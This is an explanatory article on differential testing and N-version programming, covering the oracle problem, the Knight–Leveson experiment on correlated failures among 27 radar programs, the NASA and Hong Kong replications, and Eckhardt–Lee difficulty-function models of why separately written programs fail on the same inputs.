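# Correlated failures across independent implementations and the limits of differential testing

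## How comparing implementations came to stand in for a known right answer

Differential testing finds bugs in software by running two or more programs that should do the same job on the same input and comparing their outputs. If the outputs differ, at least one of the programs is probably wrong and somebody investigates. If they agree, the tester goes on to the next input. Each program is a *version*, one of several implementations of the same specification, which is the document or shared understanding of what the program should do. The method has exposed many bugs in compilers and database systems, where competing products already implement the same language. However, it can't detect an error when every version gives the same wrong output, and running more tests doesn't remove this limitation. How serious the limitation is depends on how often separately written programs fail on the same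 input, which engineers who build fault-tolerant computers have argued about since the 1980s.

### The oracle problem

Every test needs an input and a verdict on the output. A computer can generate inputs by the million, but verdicts are hard to obtain. The procedure that supplies the verdict is called a *test oracle*, a term William Howden introduced in 1978, and the *oracle problem* is that nobody knows the right output for most inputs. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, define a "ground truth" oracle that always gives the right answer, but add that nobody can know it outside the most trivial cases.

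A machine can judge a few test results without being given the correct output. McKeeman (1998), in *Differential Testing for Software*, pointed out that a crash is never the right answer. A machine can also detect that an output has changed since the last release, which helps only if the old output was right. For other results, somebody has to work out the answer, and for a randomly generated test that usually means following the computer's tedious steps by hand.

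In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of a small program on a million inputs. The program takes simulated radar echoes, up to 100 points in a plane, and computes 241 true-or-false values in deciding whether to launch an interceptor missile. Checking 241 million values per version by hand was impractical, so they compared the versions with another program, a "gold" version that had already been through several million test cases. They conceded that the gold version and all the others could share a fault, but thought this very unlikely.

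### From running versions together to testing them together

Writing several versions of a program began as a way to keep systems running, and testing was at first a side benefit. In 1978 L. Chen and Algirdas Avizienis presented *N-version programming*, which adapted an old hardware practice to software. Engineers had long triplicated electronic components and used the majority output. Three copies of one program would all contain the same mistakes, so Chen and Avizienis proposed that separate people write N versions from one specification. The versions run in parallel, and a voter selects the majority output. Avizienis later said the approach's "fundamental conjecture" was that separate programming efforts would make similar errors at the same point improbable. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, found this statement too vague to test because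 it gives no figure for "low probability".

Davis and Weyuker arrived at a similar arrangement in 1981 through their work on testing. They were concerned with programs "written in order to determine the answer in the first place", which Elaine Weyuker called non-testable in a 1982 paper. The output of such a program can't be checked against known answers, because anyone who had the answers would not need the program. They proposed a *pseudo-oracle*, a second program for the same task, written by a different team or in a different programming language solely to check the first.

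Fault-tolerance researchers also saw that they could test the program versions they already had by comparing their outputs, a method their literature usually calls *back-to-back testing*. Knight (1987), in *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis*, called it comparison testing. This progress report to NASA, which has an appendix written jointly with Susan Brilliant, found the method recommended for nuclear reactor protection and for an automatic landing system, though nobody had yet evaluated how well it reveals faults.

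By the time McKeeman gave differential testing its name, he no longer needed to have comparison versions written for the purpose. He worked at Digital Equipment Corporation, testing C compilers, and other companies had already written compilers to compare them with. His group generated random C programs and fed each one to several compilers. At the most careful level of generation, the programs compiled, ran and printed their variables. Tests that led to crashes, endless loops or differing outputs went into separate directories for examination, while those on which all the compilers ran to completion and agreed were discarded. McKeeman described the method as substituting computer time for human effort. It found new bugs every day, most of them in the comparison compilers.

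### What a differential oracle reports and what it misses

Write *f(x)* for the intended output on input *x*, and *f*₁(*x*) and *f*₂(*x*) for the outputs of two versions. Version 1 *fails* on *x* when *f*₁(*x*) ≠ *f(x)*, and the defect in the program text that causes the failure is a *fault*. A *differential oracle* is a judge that follows this rule:

report *x* when *f*₁(*x*) ≠ *f*₂(*x*).

The intended output *f(x)* does not appear in the rule. That is its whole attraction, since nobody knows *f(x)*, and it is also where the trouble starts. Two different outputs cannot both equal *f(x)*, so every report points to a real failure of at least one version. The reverse does not hold. The oracle misses the set

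*M* = { *x* : *f*₁(*x*) = *f*₂(*x*) ≠ *f(x)* },

the inputs on which both versions give the same wrong output. More testing time uncovers more of the inputs outside *M* on which a version fails. It does nothing about *M*. A further version can help, because an input leaves *M* as soon as one version gives a different output, and that output need not even be right. An extra version can never add an input to *M*.

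Barr and colleagues call an oracle complete if it accepts all correct behaviour and sound if everything it accepts is correct. By these definitions, a differential oracle is complete but unsound.

Even completeness depends on the specification allowing only one output for each input. The C standard often allows more than one, because it leaves some constructs to the compiler writer's choice and others undefined, so two compilers can differ and both be right. McKeeman dealt with part of this problem by regenerating each suspicious test with a check around every arithmetic operation and discarding the test if, for instance, it shifted a number by more bits than the number has. These false alarms waste an investigator's time but don't affect the inputs in *M*, which raise no alarm.

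### Kinds of joint failure

"Both versions fail" can describe several situations, which have different consequences for a tester and for a voter. Suppose a specification requires rounding a decimal number to the nearest whole number, with halves going away from zero. Version A adds 0.5 and rounds down. Version B rounds halves to the nearest even number, an accepted convention but not the one specified. Version C drops the fraction and adds 1 if the fraction was a half or more, because its author overlooked negative numbers. All three store the input in the common 64-bit floating-point format, which holds about 16 significant digits, so the last two inputs below become exactly 0.5 and 1.5.

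| Input | Intended | A | B | C | Failure | Differential oracle | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | B alone | reports | right |
| −3.5 | −4 | −3 | −4 | −2 | coincident, not identical | reports | no majority |
| 0.49999999999999999999 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | identical, wrong majority | reports | wrong, blames B |
| 1.49999999999999999999 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | unanimous | silent | wrong |

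A *coincident failure* occurs when two or more versions fail on the same input, whether or not their wrong outputs match. If the wrong outputs match, it is an *identical failure*. If most but not all of the versions fail identically, they form a *wrong majority*. The oracle still reports a difference, but a vote marks the correct version as faulty (here B, which is correct by luck because its rule happens to send 0.5 to 0). A *unanimous failure* is an identical failure of every version in the comparison, and it is the only kind that a differential oracle cannot report. With only two versions, any identical failure is unanimous.

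The number of possible outputs also matters. If two programs can answer only yes or no, they give the same wrong answer whenever both fail on the same input.

In his 1988 doctoral thesis, Mark Joseph objected to counting the cases in the table's second row, where all three outputs differ, as failures of an N-version system, because the system produces a wrong result only when the errors are similar. Knight and Leveson replied that a system also fails if it produces no result when it should; otherwise anyone could make a program as reliable as they liked by having it abort on every run. That seems right for a system that has to keep an aircraft flying. Testers don't need to settle the question, since three different outputs are worth investigating either way.

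### Detection asks less than voting

Comparing versions raises a report if even one disagrees, but a majority vote is right only if most of the versions are. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) quantifies this difference. Let *p* be the probability that a version contains no fault, and assume pessimistically that faulty versions all contain similar faults. Three versions under a majority vote are then certain to mask every failure only if at least two of them are fault-free, which has probability *p*²(3 − 2*p*). Two versions that shut the system down whenever they disagree are unsafe only if both are faulty, which has probability (1 − *p*)². For *p* = 0.9, the risk is 0.028 for the voting triple and 0.01 for the pair. The triple requires one more program, yet its risk is 1 + 2*p* times the pair's, or nearly three times as large when *p* is close to 1.

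When two programs running as a pair disagree, the system has to stop normal operation, so engineers used pairs where there was a safe state to fall back on. On the Airbus A310, two different programs controlled the slats and flaps, and a lasting disagreement between them disconnected the system, because the aircraft could continue and land without it. Swedish State Railways ran two programs for signalling around Gothenburg and turned the lights red if their outputs differed.

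In testing, a disagreement between versions can safely be left to an engineer. The engineer still has to find out which version is wrong, and may be tempted to let the majority decide. McKeeman suggested ranking competing compilers by how often each departs from the majority in a million tests, and left it to the losing compilers' developers to fix their bugs "or prove the majority wrong".

Some recent methods rely entirely on the majority. In *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) have a language model, an AI system that generates text and code, write many candidate programs for one task. They run the candidates on automatically generated inputs, sort them into two clusters by behaviour and give the user the program at the centre of the larger cluster. They write that agreement "suggests the likelihood of correctness". The procedure reduces the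 effort of choosing a program, and it improved the results in their trials on four models. But because it uses agreement as evidence that a program is right, it gives the user a wrong program when the majority is wrong, whereas a plain differential test would at least have flagged the disagreement.

### The arithmetic that made comparison attractive

Take two programs that each fail on one input in 1,000. If their failures are independent, meaning that a failure of one on a random input says nothing about whether the other fails there, then the probability that both fail is the product

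1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000.

In a million random inputs, the first program would fail about a thousand times, and comparison with the second would expose all but about one of those failures. Even that one might be caught, since the two wrong outputs could differ. With a third program of the same quality, the chance of all three failing together would be one in a billion. Probabilities this low are very hard to get in any other way. Knight and Leveson noted that certification for commercial aircraft in practice requires a critical system to fail no more than once in a billion hours of operation, and that no reasonable amount of testing on a single program can establish a failure rate that low.

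The result depends entirely on multiplying the two programs' failure rates. Suppose the second program fails on one in ten of the inputs that make the first fail, and gives the same wrong output. Comparing them then misses about 100 failures in a million inputs instead of one, although neither program has become less reliable.

In 1986, Knight and Leveson described a common argument for writing safety-critical programs twice, which assumed that the two versions would fail independently. Working out correct outputs for real-time software is difficult and expensive, but two separately written programs were thought unlikely to contain identical faults. A tester could therefore run both on a very large number of cases and accept the output as correct wherever they agreed, without checking it further. Knight and Leveson found this argument in work by C. V. Ramamoorthy and colleagues and in two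 papers from the group of Udo Voges, who worked on reactor shutdown systems. Others argued that because voting makes up for weak versions, each version could be less reliable than a single program would have to be. One suggestion was to buy the software by mail order from hobbyist programmers.

The early evidence was partly circular. Knight and Leveson pointed out that in two previous experiments with pairs of programs, one of them by Ramamoorthy's group, the researchers had assumed the outputs were correct whenever the programs agreed, without checking them independently. Any error the programs shared would have counted as a success. Such an experiment cannot distinguish programs that never fail together from programs that often do. When Knight and Leveson ran an experiment that did check the outputs independently, they found that the programs' failures were not independent.

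### When somebody is looking for the failing input

The arithmetic above applies to inputs that arrive at random. A flap controller's inputs depend on the weather and the pilot, so if one input in a billion makes it fail, it may never receive one. An attacker, however, can choose the input. Suppose two programs for checking digital signatures both accept the same kind of forged signature, which a random generator would produce about once in a billion tries. A million random tests have about one chance in a thousand of including such a forgery, and even then comparing the programs' results would not reveal the error, because both accept it. An attacker who finds such a forgery, perhaps by reading the source code, can use it repeatedly.

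Failing inputs can be very hard to hit by chance even when an attacker has many to choose from. In another appendix to the NASA report, Paul Ammann and Knight mapped where some of the radar programs failed by varying two coordinates over a fine grid and holding everything else fixed. The failures filled solid patches, with no correct results inside them at the resolution of the grid. The patches differed so much in size that Ammann and Knight drew one with grid points 0.2 apart and another with points 0.000001 apart, on coordinates that run from −40 to 40. A test that falls close to a patch but outside it doesn't reveal the failure, and random tests will hardly ever land in the smaller patch, but someone who knows where it is can use any point inside.

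For security, then, a small *M* gives little assurance unless it is empty, and even exact independence would not make it empty. Suppose a program's input is a single 64-bit number, with all values equally likely. If it and a second version each fail independently on one input in 1,000, both fail on about 18 trillion inputs.

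## Experiments with programs written separately by people

Knight and Leveson set up their 1986 experiment to test the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote the missile-launch program in Pascal from the same specification. All were graduate students or final-year undergraduates. Knight and Leveson told them not to discuss the work with each other but let them use any reference books, because two companies might also consult the same textbook. Students asked questions by email so that nobody could pick up a hint in conversation. If a question exposed a general flaw in the specification, every student received the answer.

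The Research Triangle Institute had used an earlier text of the specification in a study with three versions and found ambiguities in it, so Knight and Leveson rewrote it. They also gave every student the same function for comparing real numbers to six significant digits, because two correct programs can differ in the last digits if they do the same arithmetic in a different order.

Each student received 15 sets of inputs with the expected outputs for debugging. A finished program then had to pass an acceptance test of 200 random inputs. Each program was given a different 200, because a common set would have filtered the same faults out of all of them. The million random tests then ran intermittently on fifteen computers between May and September 1984. A version failed a test if it crashed or if any of its 241 true-or-false values differed from those of the gold version. Knight and Leveson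 estimated that a real radar would detect an unusual event perhaps every ten minutes, so a million such events would represent about twenty years of service.

### Ten times more joint failures than chance allows

Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six of the 27 never failed, 23 gave the right output on more than 99.9% of the tests, and the worst did so on 99%. The average program failed about 700 of the million tests. Most of the programs were more reliable than their programmers had guessed.

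How often should such programs fail together by chance? Let *p*ᵢ be the fraction of tests on which version *i* failed. If the versions fail independently, the probability that two or more of them fail on the same test is

*P* = 1 − *P*₀ − *P*₁,

where *P*₀ = ∏(1 − *p*ᵢ) is the probability that none fails and *P*₁ = *P*₀ Σ *p*ᵢ/(1 − *p*ᵢ) is the probability that exactly one does. Because every *p*ᵢ is tiny, *P* is very nearly the sum of the products *p*ᵢ*p*ⱼ over all pairs of versions, and the published failure counts give that sum directly:

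½[(Σ*p*ᵢ)² − Σ*p*ᵢ²] = ½[0.018962² − 0.000104] ≈ 0.000128.

A small correction for tests on which three versions fail brings the expected number down to about 127 in a million. In fact two or more versions failed on 1,255 tests, ten times as many. To see whether luck could explain the gap, Knight and Leveson computed

*z* = (*K* − *nP*) / √(*nP*(1 − *P*)),

with *K* = 1,255 joint failures in *n* = 1,000,000 tests. Under independence *z* would exceed 2.33 only once in a hundred experiments. They obtained 100.51, which corresponds to an expected count of 126.

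If failures were independent, three or more versions would be expected to fail together on fewer than one of the million tests. They did so on 704, including two on which eight versions failed.

Every common fault that Knight and Leveson had analysed when they published involved programs from both universities, whose students lived some 3,000 miles apart and did not know each other. Being taught at the same university therefore does not seem to explain these faults.

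### Mistakes that several programmers made

The 27 programs contained 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. The two unshared faults that Knight and Leveson describe are ordinary slips. One programmer forgot to set a function's result on one path, so the program used whatever was in memory, which caused 607 failures. Another wrote y[i] instead of y[j], which caused 1,297 failures.

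The shared faults were subtler. One condition in the specification depends on whether the angle formed by three radar points differs from 180 degrees by more than a given amount. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but the cosine hardly changes near 180 degrees. An angle of 3.14109 radians differs from π (3.14159) in the fifth significant digit, but its cosine, −0.999999875, rounds to −1.00000, the cosine of π. A comparison limited to six digits therefore treats the two angles as equal. This fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four versions, but it made more than one of them fail on the same test only eight times, which shows that programmers can make the same mistake without their programs sharing many failures.

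The second mistake behaved differently. A program can test whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them, the vertex. The points are in line if the angle is 0 degrees, with the other two points on the same side of the vertex, or 180 degrees, with the vertex between them. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Because the rest of their algorithms differed, this mistake made one program fail 231 times and another only 37 times, but the first program also failed on all 37 of the inputs that made the second fail.

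Knight and Leveson attributed the first mistake to a poor grasp of numerical analysis and the second to an incomplete analysis of the geometry. In their opinion, none of the common faults came from an ambiguity or gap in the specification. They thought some parts of the problem might be harder than others, and when they asked the students which parts had given them the most trouble, the answers were surprisingly similar. They also raised the possibility that compilers and tests catch random slips more easily, so that the remaining faults are disproportionately the ones that programmers share. The experiment can't rule this out, because it recorded only the faults that survived.

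### The same results read as a differential test

Knight and Leveson were interested in voting, but their counts also go a long way towards showing how many failures a comparison between versions would have exposed. Of the 16,461 tests on which at least one version failed, 92% caused exactly one to fail, so comparing that version with any other would have revealed a discrepancy. Comparison also looks excellent when the results are averaged over all possible pairs, because both versions failed together on only 13 tests in a million, while an average version failed on about 700.

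But the average owes a great deal to version 22, which produced half of all the failures and mostly failed alone. Individual pairs could do far worse. Knight and Leveson published the number of joint failures for every pair with one program from each university, and a few of these pairs show the range:

| Version | Its failures | Compared with | Failures of that version | Both failed | Expected if independent |
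|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 97 | 3 | 2,297 | 94 | 0.2 |
| 25 | 97 | 6 | 1,149 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 8 | 323 | 20 | 936 | 323 | 0.3 |
| 7 | 71 | 12 | 427 | 71 | 0.03 |
| 22 | 9,656 | 3 | 2,297 | 52 | 22 |
| 24 | 260 | 3 | 2,297 | 0 | 0.6 |

Version 25 failed on 97 tests, and version 3 failed on 94 of the same tests, so a tester comparing the two might have seen only three of version 25's failures. Comparing version 25 with version 6 would have revealed all 97, although version 6 failed nearly twelve times as often. An unreliable program can therefore be useful for comparison if it fails on different tests. Adding a third version to versions 3 and 25 would not necessarily have helped. Version 8 also failed on 94 of the 97 tests, so versions 3, 8 and 25 must have failed together on at least 91.

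In Knight and Leveson's tests, no more than eight of the 27 versions ever failed on the same test. Any nine versions would therefore have included a correct one on every test, and comparing all 27 would have exposed every recorded failure.

All these figures are upper limits on the failures a comparison would have missed, because the 1986 paper counts coincident failures but does not say how many were identical. A version failed if any of its 241 values was wrong, so two versions could fail on the same test and still disagree with each other. After John Kelly, a former student of Avizienis, objected to voting on all 241 values as a block, Knight and Leveson repeated the votes value by value and got the same results. If the failing versions had usually been wrong about different values, the results would have improved, because a correct third version and one of the failing versions would have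 formed a majority on each value. This suggests that versions which failed together usually had at least one wrong value in common. They could still have differed in some of the other 240, and a differential oracle needs only one difference to detect a failure.

### What the critics objected to

Avizienis and three of his former students, Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, had promoted N-version programming, and they argued over several years that the experiment had measured the quality of a class assignment. The programmers were students who worked alone for one term, with no required development method. The specification was six pages long, and the shortest program was 327 lines. Joseph called 200 acceptance tests completely unacceptable for software on which lives depend. Avizienis conjectured that his own stricter process would have removed most of the faults before acceptance.

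He and Lyu cited as evidence an experiment at their own university, UCLA, where six paid two-person teams spent twelve weeks writing flight-control software in six programming languages. The teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of those faults was identical.

Knight and Leveson replied that this counted faults, whereas independence is a property of failures, and that nobody had tested the UCLA programs for it. Different faults can make programs fail on the same input, and identical faults can cause failures on mostly different inputs, as the cosine mistake did. They also noted that later testing of the UCLA programs found five more faults, two of which were identical, compared with two of the 82 found before acceptance. These numbers are small, but they fit the suspicion that shared faults are the ones that survive testing.

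Knight and Leveson conceded that their programs were small but said that the UCLA programs were too. The UCLA Pascal version had 1,288 lines, whereas a medium-sized program had at least 50,000. The UCLA specification was longer, at 64 pages, largely because it prescribed algorithms and intermediate values, which left the programmers less room to differ. Knight and Leveson's average version failed on 0.07% of inputs, compared with 27% in an earlier UCLA experiment by Kelly, though they acknowledged that Kelly may have picked difficult inputs. The 200 acceptance tests checked that each program was fit for the experiment and were not meant to replace proper testing, which the students did beforehand.

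All the university experiments used students, so the objection that students don't represent professional programmers applied to the critics' experiments as well. It isn't obvious whether professionals would make more or fewer common errors. Knight and Leveson thought students might make more random errors, and therefore fewer common ones. One participant at Irvine had more than ten years of professional experience in scientific programming, and the failures of that participant's program correlated with those of a program written by a Virginia student with no such experience.

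Avizienis objected to the word "experiment" because it implies that others can repeat the procedure. But Knight and Leveson had printed the full specification, so others could repeat their study. Shape of Code's *reliability via n version programming* (2026) reports that Ron, Baudry and Monperrus did so in 2026 with programs written by coding agents.

The reply's account of the data holds up well. It does not establish that a stricter process would make no difference, but Knight and Leveson did not claim this, and they limited their conclusion to "the particular problem that was programmed". Settling whether a stricter process matters would take a controlled trial in which teams write the same program with and without it, and nobody had run one.

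### Different mistakes, same inputs

Analysis of the faults gave some reason to doubt that better working conditions would help much. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, traced the failures of each of the 27 programs to the responsible code. Some programmers had made equivalent logical errors. Other errors appeared unrelated, and were sometimes in unrelated parts of the program, but the programs still failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would allow.

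Brilliant and colleagues were puzzled at first that programs with different faults failed on the same inputs. They attributed this to special-case inputs that cause difficulty in several parts of the solution. For example, when two successive radar points coincide, the angle at that point is undefined. One programmer might mishandle the angle, while another handles it correctly but mishandles the circle that has to contain the points, so both programs fail on that input. Brilliant and colleagues concluded that minor changes in the development environment would not do much to reduce such faults, because the difficulty lies in the problem.

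Differential testing is likely to miss equivalent errors, because programs that share them will probably give the same wrong output. Programs that fail on the same input for different reasons are more likely to give different outputs. In the progress report to NASA, Brilliant and Knight add that two faults with exactly the same failure behaviour were very rare in the 27 programs. Far more often, two faults caused identical failures on some inputs while each also caused failures of its own on others. A tester who keeps going will eventually find one of these separate failures, so the overlap delays the discovery of the fault but does not prevent it.

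Of the two programs with the 180-degree mistake, the first failed alone on 194 tests, so comparison would have exposed its fault quickly. The second failed only on tests that the first also failed. If their wrong outputs matched, comparison would have revealed the second program's 37 failures only after somebody repaired the first.

### A larger task, with a more careful process

NASA's Langley Research Center had meanwhile sponsored an experiment that met several of the critics' demands. In 1985, twenty teams of two graduate students at four American universities spent ten weeks writing Pascal programs for part of an aircraft's navigation system. The program estimates the aircraft's acceleration from eight sensors mounted on the faces of a half-octahedron, and must detect failed sensors and work without them. The specification caused a good deal of trouble, and *Development of N-version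 software samples for an experiment in software fault tolerance*, the report on this phase, reprints more than 200 questions the teams asked about it.

Many of the twenty programs were poor before independent validation. In *A Practical Implementation of Maximum Likelihood Voting*, Kim, Vouk and McAllister later ran the unvalidated versions on two sets of 500 random inputs and judged them on the three most critical outputs. Five of the programs each failed on 58% of the first set and 59% of the second. These matching rates suggest a common fault, though failure rates alone can't prove it.

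System testing then uncovered 61 distinct faults. According to *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability*, fewer than 12% of them were correlated to any degree, but similar faults affected as many as 14 of the 20 programs. Most of the seven similar faults were trivial and easy to catch with proper testing. The two difficult ones both came from ambiguities in the specification. The teams' shared specification was therefore partly at fault, unlike in the missile-launch programs.

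Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues (1991), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Software Redundancy as a Strategy for Improving Reliability*, ran the validated programs on about 920,000 further inputs. The group included both Knight and Kelly, who had been on opposite sides of the dispute. Seven of the twenty versions passed every test, but as many as eight of the others failed on the same one. Like Knight and Leveson, the group rejected the hypothesis that versions fail independently. On average, a single version failed on about 0.6% of the inputs and a majority vote of three versions on about 0.02%. In *Software Reliability Experiments Data Analysis and Investigation*, Walker and Caglayan (1991) examined the errors behind the joint failures and, like Brilliant and colleagues, found that both related and unrelated mistakes could cause programs to fail together. That finding was therefore not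 specific to one small geometry problem.

### Seventeen years later in Hong Kong

The most favourable results for separate development come from a repetition of the NASA task. In *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* (2005), Cai, Lyu and Vouk report on 34 teams of four final-year undergraduates at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, who wrote the navigation program in C over twelve weeks in 2002. The teams worked from a mature specification with the known errors removed, and their programs had to pass about 1,200 acceptance tests. In 100,000 later random tests, 30 of the 34 versions never failed, and the other four failed 2, 618, 1,351 and 2,760 times. Two versions failed together on 57 tests, but three versions never failed on the same test.

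Some of the mistakes that the Hong Kong teams made before acceptance had also appeared in the NASA experiment. Each sensor reading occupies 12 bits, and the program has to discard any higher bits. Eleven of the twenty NASA teams forgot to do this, as did four of the Hong Kong teams, working in another country and another programming language. The most common fault, a wrong setting for the display, occurred in 13 of the 34 programs. The display was one of the easier parts of the task and was clearly specified, so difficulty can't fully explain shared faults. Cai and colleagues suspect that programmers paid the display too little attention because it looked simple.

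Multiplying the versions' failure rates, as Knight and Leveson did, gives an expected total of about 63 joint failures if the versions fail independently, close to the 57 observed. The totals are close because departures from independence in opposite directions offset each other. Versions 22 and 34 failed together 25 times when chance predicts 8, while versions 22 and 29 never failed together when chance predicts 17.

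How often two versions fail together depends largely on the circumstances in which each one fails. Version 29 failed only in exceptional situations, outside the six normal sensor states that Cai and colleagues distinguish. Versions 22 and 34 failed mostly when exactly one further sensor broke down during a test. If their failures were independent within each sensor state, these two versions would be expected to fail together 23 or 24 times in total, which is very close to the 25 observed. Two programs can thus look strongly dependent over all inputs merely because the same kind of input is hard for both. The same calculation does not account for versions 29 and 34, which failed together 32 times when 18 were expected. Cai and colleagues found related faults in that pair.

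They also claim that a majority vote of three versions was about 15,000 times as reliable as a single version. This figure is wrong because they divided the 57 joint failures by the 5,984 possible groups of three. Each pair of versions belongs to 32 such groups, and a joint failure makes the vote fail in all of them. With the correct count, the average group fails 0.3 times in 100,000 tests and the average version fails 139 times, so the vote is about 450 times as reliable, which is still a large improvement. Their alternative estimate of 900 to 20,000 times depends on the same miscount.

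Cai and colleagues' figures for NASA's programs also conflict. They put the average NASA version's failure rate at 6.9%, about fifty times that of their own versions, but elsewhere they mention almost 100,000 failures in total, which is well under 1% per version. If the rate was 0.6%, as Knight and Leveson report, the Hong Kong versions were about four times as reliable. Failures also overlapped less in the Hong Kong versions, and no three versions failed together. The better specification may well explain much of the improvement, but the teams, the language, the amount of testing before acceptance and programming education had also changed over two decades, so the experiment can't show which of these changes mattered.

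### Three ordinary versions or one good one

Voting can still be useful, and the missile-launch programs provide some of the best evidence in its favour. Hatton (1997), in *N-version design versus one good version*, argued that the debate should have been about whether three programs together do better than a single program built with the whole budget, rather than whether the three fail independently. Boeing had chosen one very good version for the 777, whereas Airbus at least partly used different versions side by side. Hatton concluded that using several versions was significantly better, especially where failure is expensive, and that its advantage was likely to grow.

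In Knight and Leveson's data, the average version failed on about 700 inputs in a million and the average majority vote of three versions failed on about 37, which makes the vote 19 times as reliable. If the versions had failed independently, the vote would have been more than 600 times as reliable, so correlated failures eliminated nearly all of the expected gain. Still, a single program would have to be 19 times as reliable as the average version to match the vote, and Hatton didn't believe that even the best development methods of the time could achieve that.

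Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, accepted that voting helps on average but questioned whether the factor of 19 applied to other programs. To imitate a better development process, they removed the worst versions from Knight and Leveson's set one at a time. The factor fell to 11 without version 22 and to 7 without the four worst versions, because part of the gain had come from outvoting a few bad programs. As they removed still more versions, the factor rose again, reaching 92 at one point. This supports Hatton, although by then so few failures remained that the ratios were unstable.

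The results for the NASA programs were less encouraging. Littlewood and colleagues calculated the factor separately for six states of the sensors. It was 64 in a state where the average version failed on 0.6% of inputs, but only 2 in the state where versions were most reliable. If that pattern is typical, voting helps least with software that is already very reliable, where engineers had most wanted it to help. Littlewood and colleagues admitted that neither experiment was designed to answer this question. In their preliminary modelling, the dependence between versions could rise or fall as the versions improved. Which happens depends on how the remaining failures are spread over the inputs. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had described this spread with a probability model in 1985.

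## Why separately written programs fail on the same inputs: the probability models

Multiplying two failure rates correctly predicts how often an average pair of programs will fail together only if every input is equally hard to get right. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) concluded that when some inputs are harder than others, even programs written in complete isolation will fail together more often than multiplication predicts. They published a year before Knight and Leveson's results, so they did not fit their model to those data.

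### A random program and a random input

Eckhardt and Lee imagined the population of all programs that people might write from a given specification, some much more likely than others. Writing a version amounts to drawing one program at random from this population. In this model, two versions are separately written if the draw of one does not affect the draw of the other. The input is also drawn at random, from a fixed distribution that describes how people use the software.

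For each input *x*, let θ(*x*) be the probability that a randomly drawn program fails on *x*. Eckhardt and Lee called this the intensity of coincident errors, but most later papers call it the *difficulty function*. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, illustrate it with a toy case with four possible programs and five possible inputs. In the table, 1 marks a failure.

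| | Chance of this program | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Input 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Program 2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Program 3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Program 4 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| θ | | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| How often the input occurs | | 99% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.45% | 0.05% |

Programs 2 and 3 fail on input 3, so its difficulty is 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6.

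### From difficulty to joint failure

Write E[θ] for the average of θ over random inputs. A random version fails on a random input with probability

*P*(one fails) = E[θ].

Now hold the input fixed at *x* and draw two versions. The draws are independent, so

*P*(both fail on *x*) = θ(*x*) × θ(*x*) = θ(*x*)².

For any given input, then, the two versions do fail independently. To get the probability for a random input, average θ(*x*)² over all inputs:

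*P*(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The last step uses the definition of the variance, Var(θ), which measures how widely θ varies around its average. (E[θ])² is the result of multiplying the two versions' failure probabilities. A variance is never negative, so the true probability that both fail is never lower than this product, and the two are equal only if θ has the same value for every input that occurs in use. In the toy case, one version fails with probability 0.0058. Multiplication gives 0.000034 for two versions, but the true probability is 0.0037, about 110 times as high.

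Two programs can fail independently on each particular input and yet not on a random one, because a failure is evidence about the input. A random input is probably easy. If the first program fails on it, the input is more likely to be hard, so the second program is more likely to fail too, even though neither has influenced the other. Eckhardt and Lee compared this to tossing two similar coins under varying conditions. In their example, there are two equally likely conditions, and each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under one and 0.6 under the other. Each coin therefore lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability ½(0.4²) + ½(0.6²) = 0.26, rather than the 0.25 expected if the tosses were independent.

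The formula gives an average over all the pairs that might have been drawn. A particular pair can do much better or worse, as version 25 of the radar programs did with version 6 and with version 3 in Knight and Leveson's counts.

### One hard input in a hundred

Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, with θ = 0.09, and that θ = 0.0001 for the rest. Each version then fails about once in 1,000 inputs:

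E[θ] = 0.01 × 0.09 + 0.99 × 0.0001 = 0.000999.

The probability that both fail is

E[θ²] = 0.01 × 0.09² + 0.99 × 0.0001² ≈ 0.000081,

or 8.1 in 100,000, which is 81 times the independent figure of about one in a million. Dividing it by the failure rate of one version shows that the second version fails on about 8% of the inputs that defeat the first. Someone who compares the two will therefore miss at most 8% of either version's failures. That is still a good test, but under independence the limit would have been 0.1%.

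Nine out of ten of a version's failures, and practically all the joint failures, happen on the hard inputs. If θ were 0.000999 on every input, the overall failure rate would be the same, but the versions would fail independently. For this reason, Eckhardt and Lee warned against taking rare failures as a sign of independence. θ cannot be constant when all the programs handle most inputs correctly and a few of them fail on a small remainder, which is probably true of most software that has been through some testing.

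Hard inputs matter even more as a tester adds versions, because the probability that *n* versions all fail is E[θⁿ], which depends increasingly on the highest values of θ as *n* grows. In the example, a third version fails on 9% of the inputs on which the first two both fail. All three fail on about 7 inputs in a million, compared with one in a billion if failures were independent.

Eckhardt and Lee made a similar calculation for voting. They had no data on θ, so they assumed θ was zero on nearly 99% of inputs and never above 0.10, which makes a single version fail on about 2 inputs in 10,000. If failures were independent, five versions would be enough for a majority vote that fails less than once in a billion inputs. With the assumed θ, reaching that failure rate would take seventeen versions.

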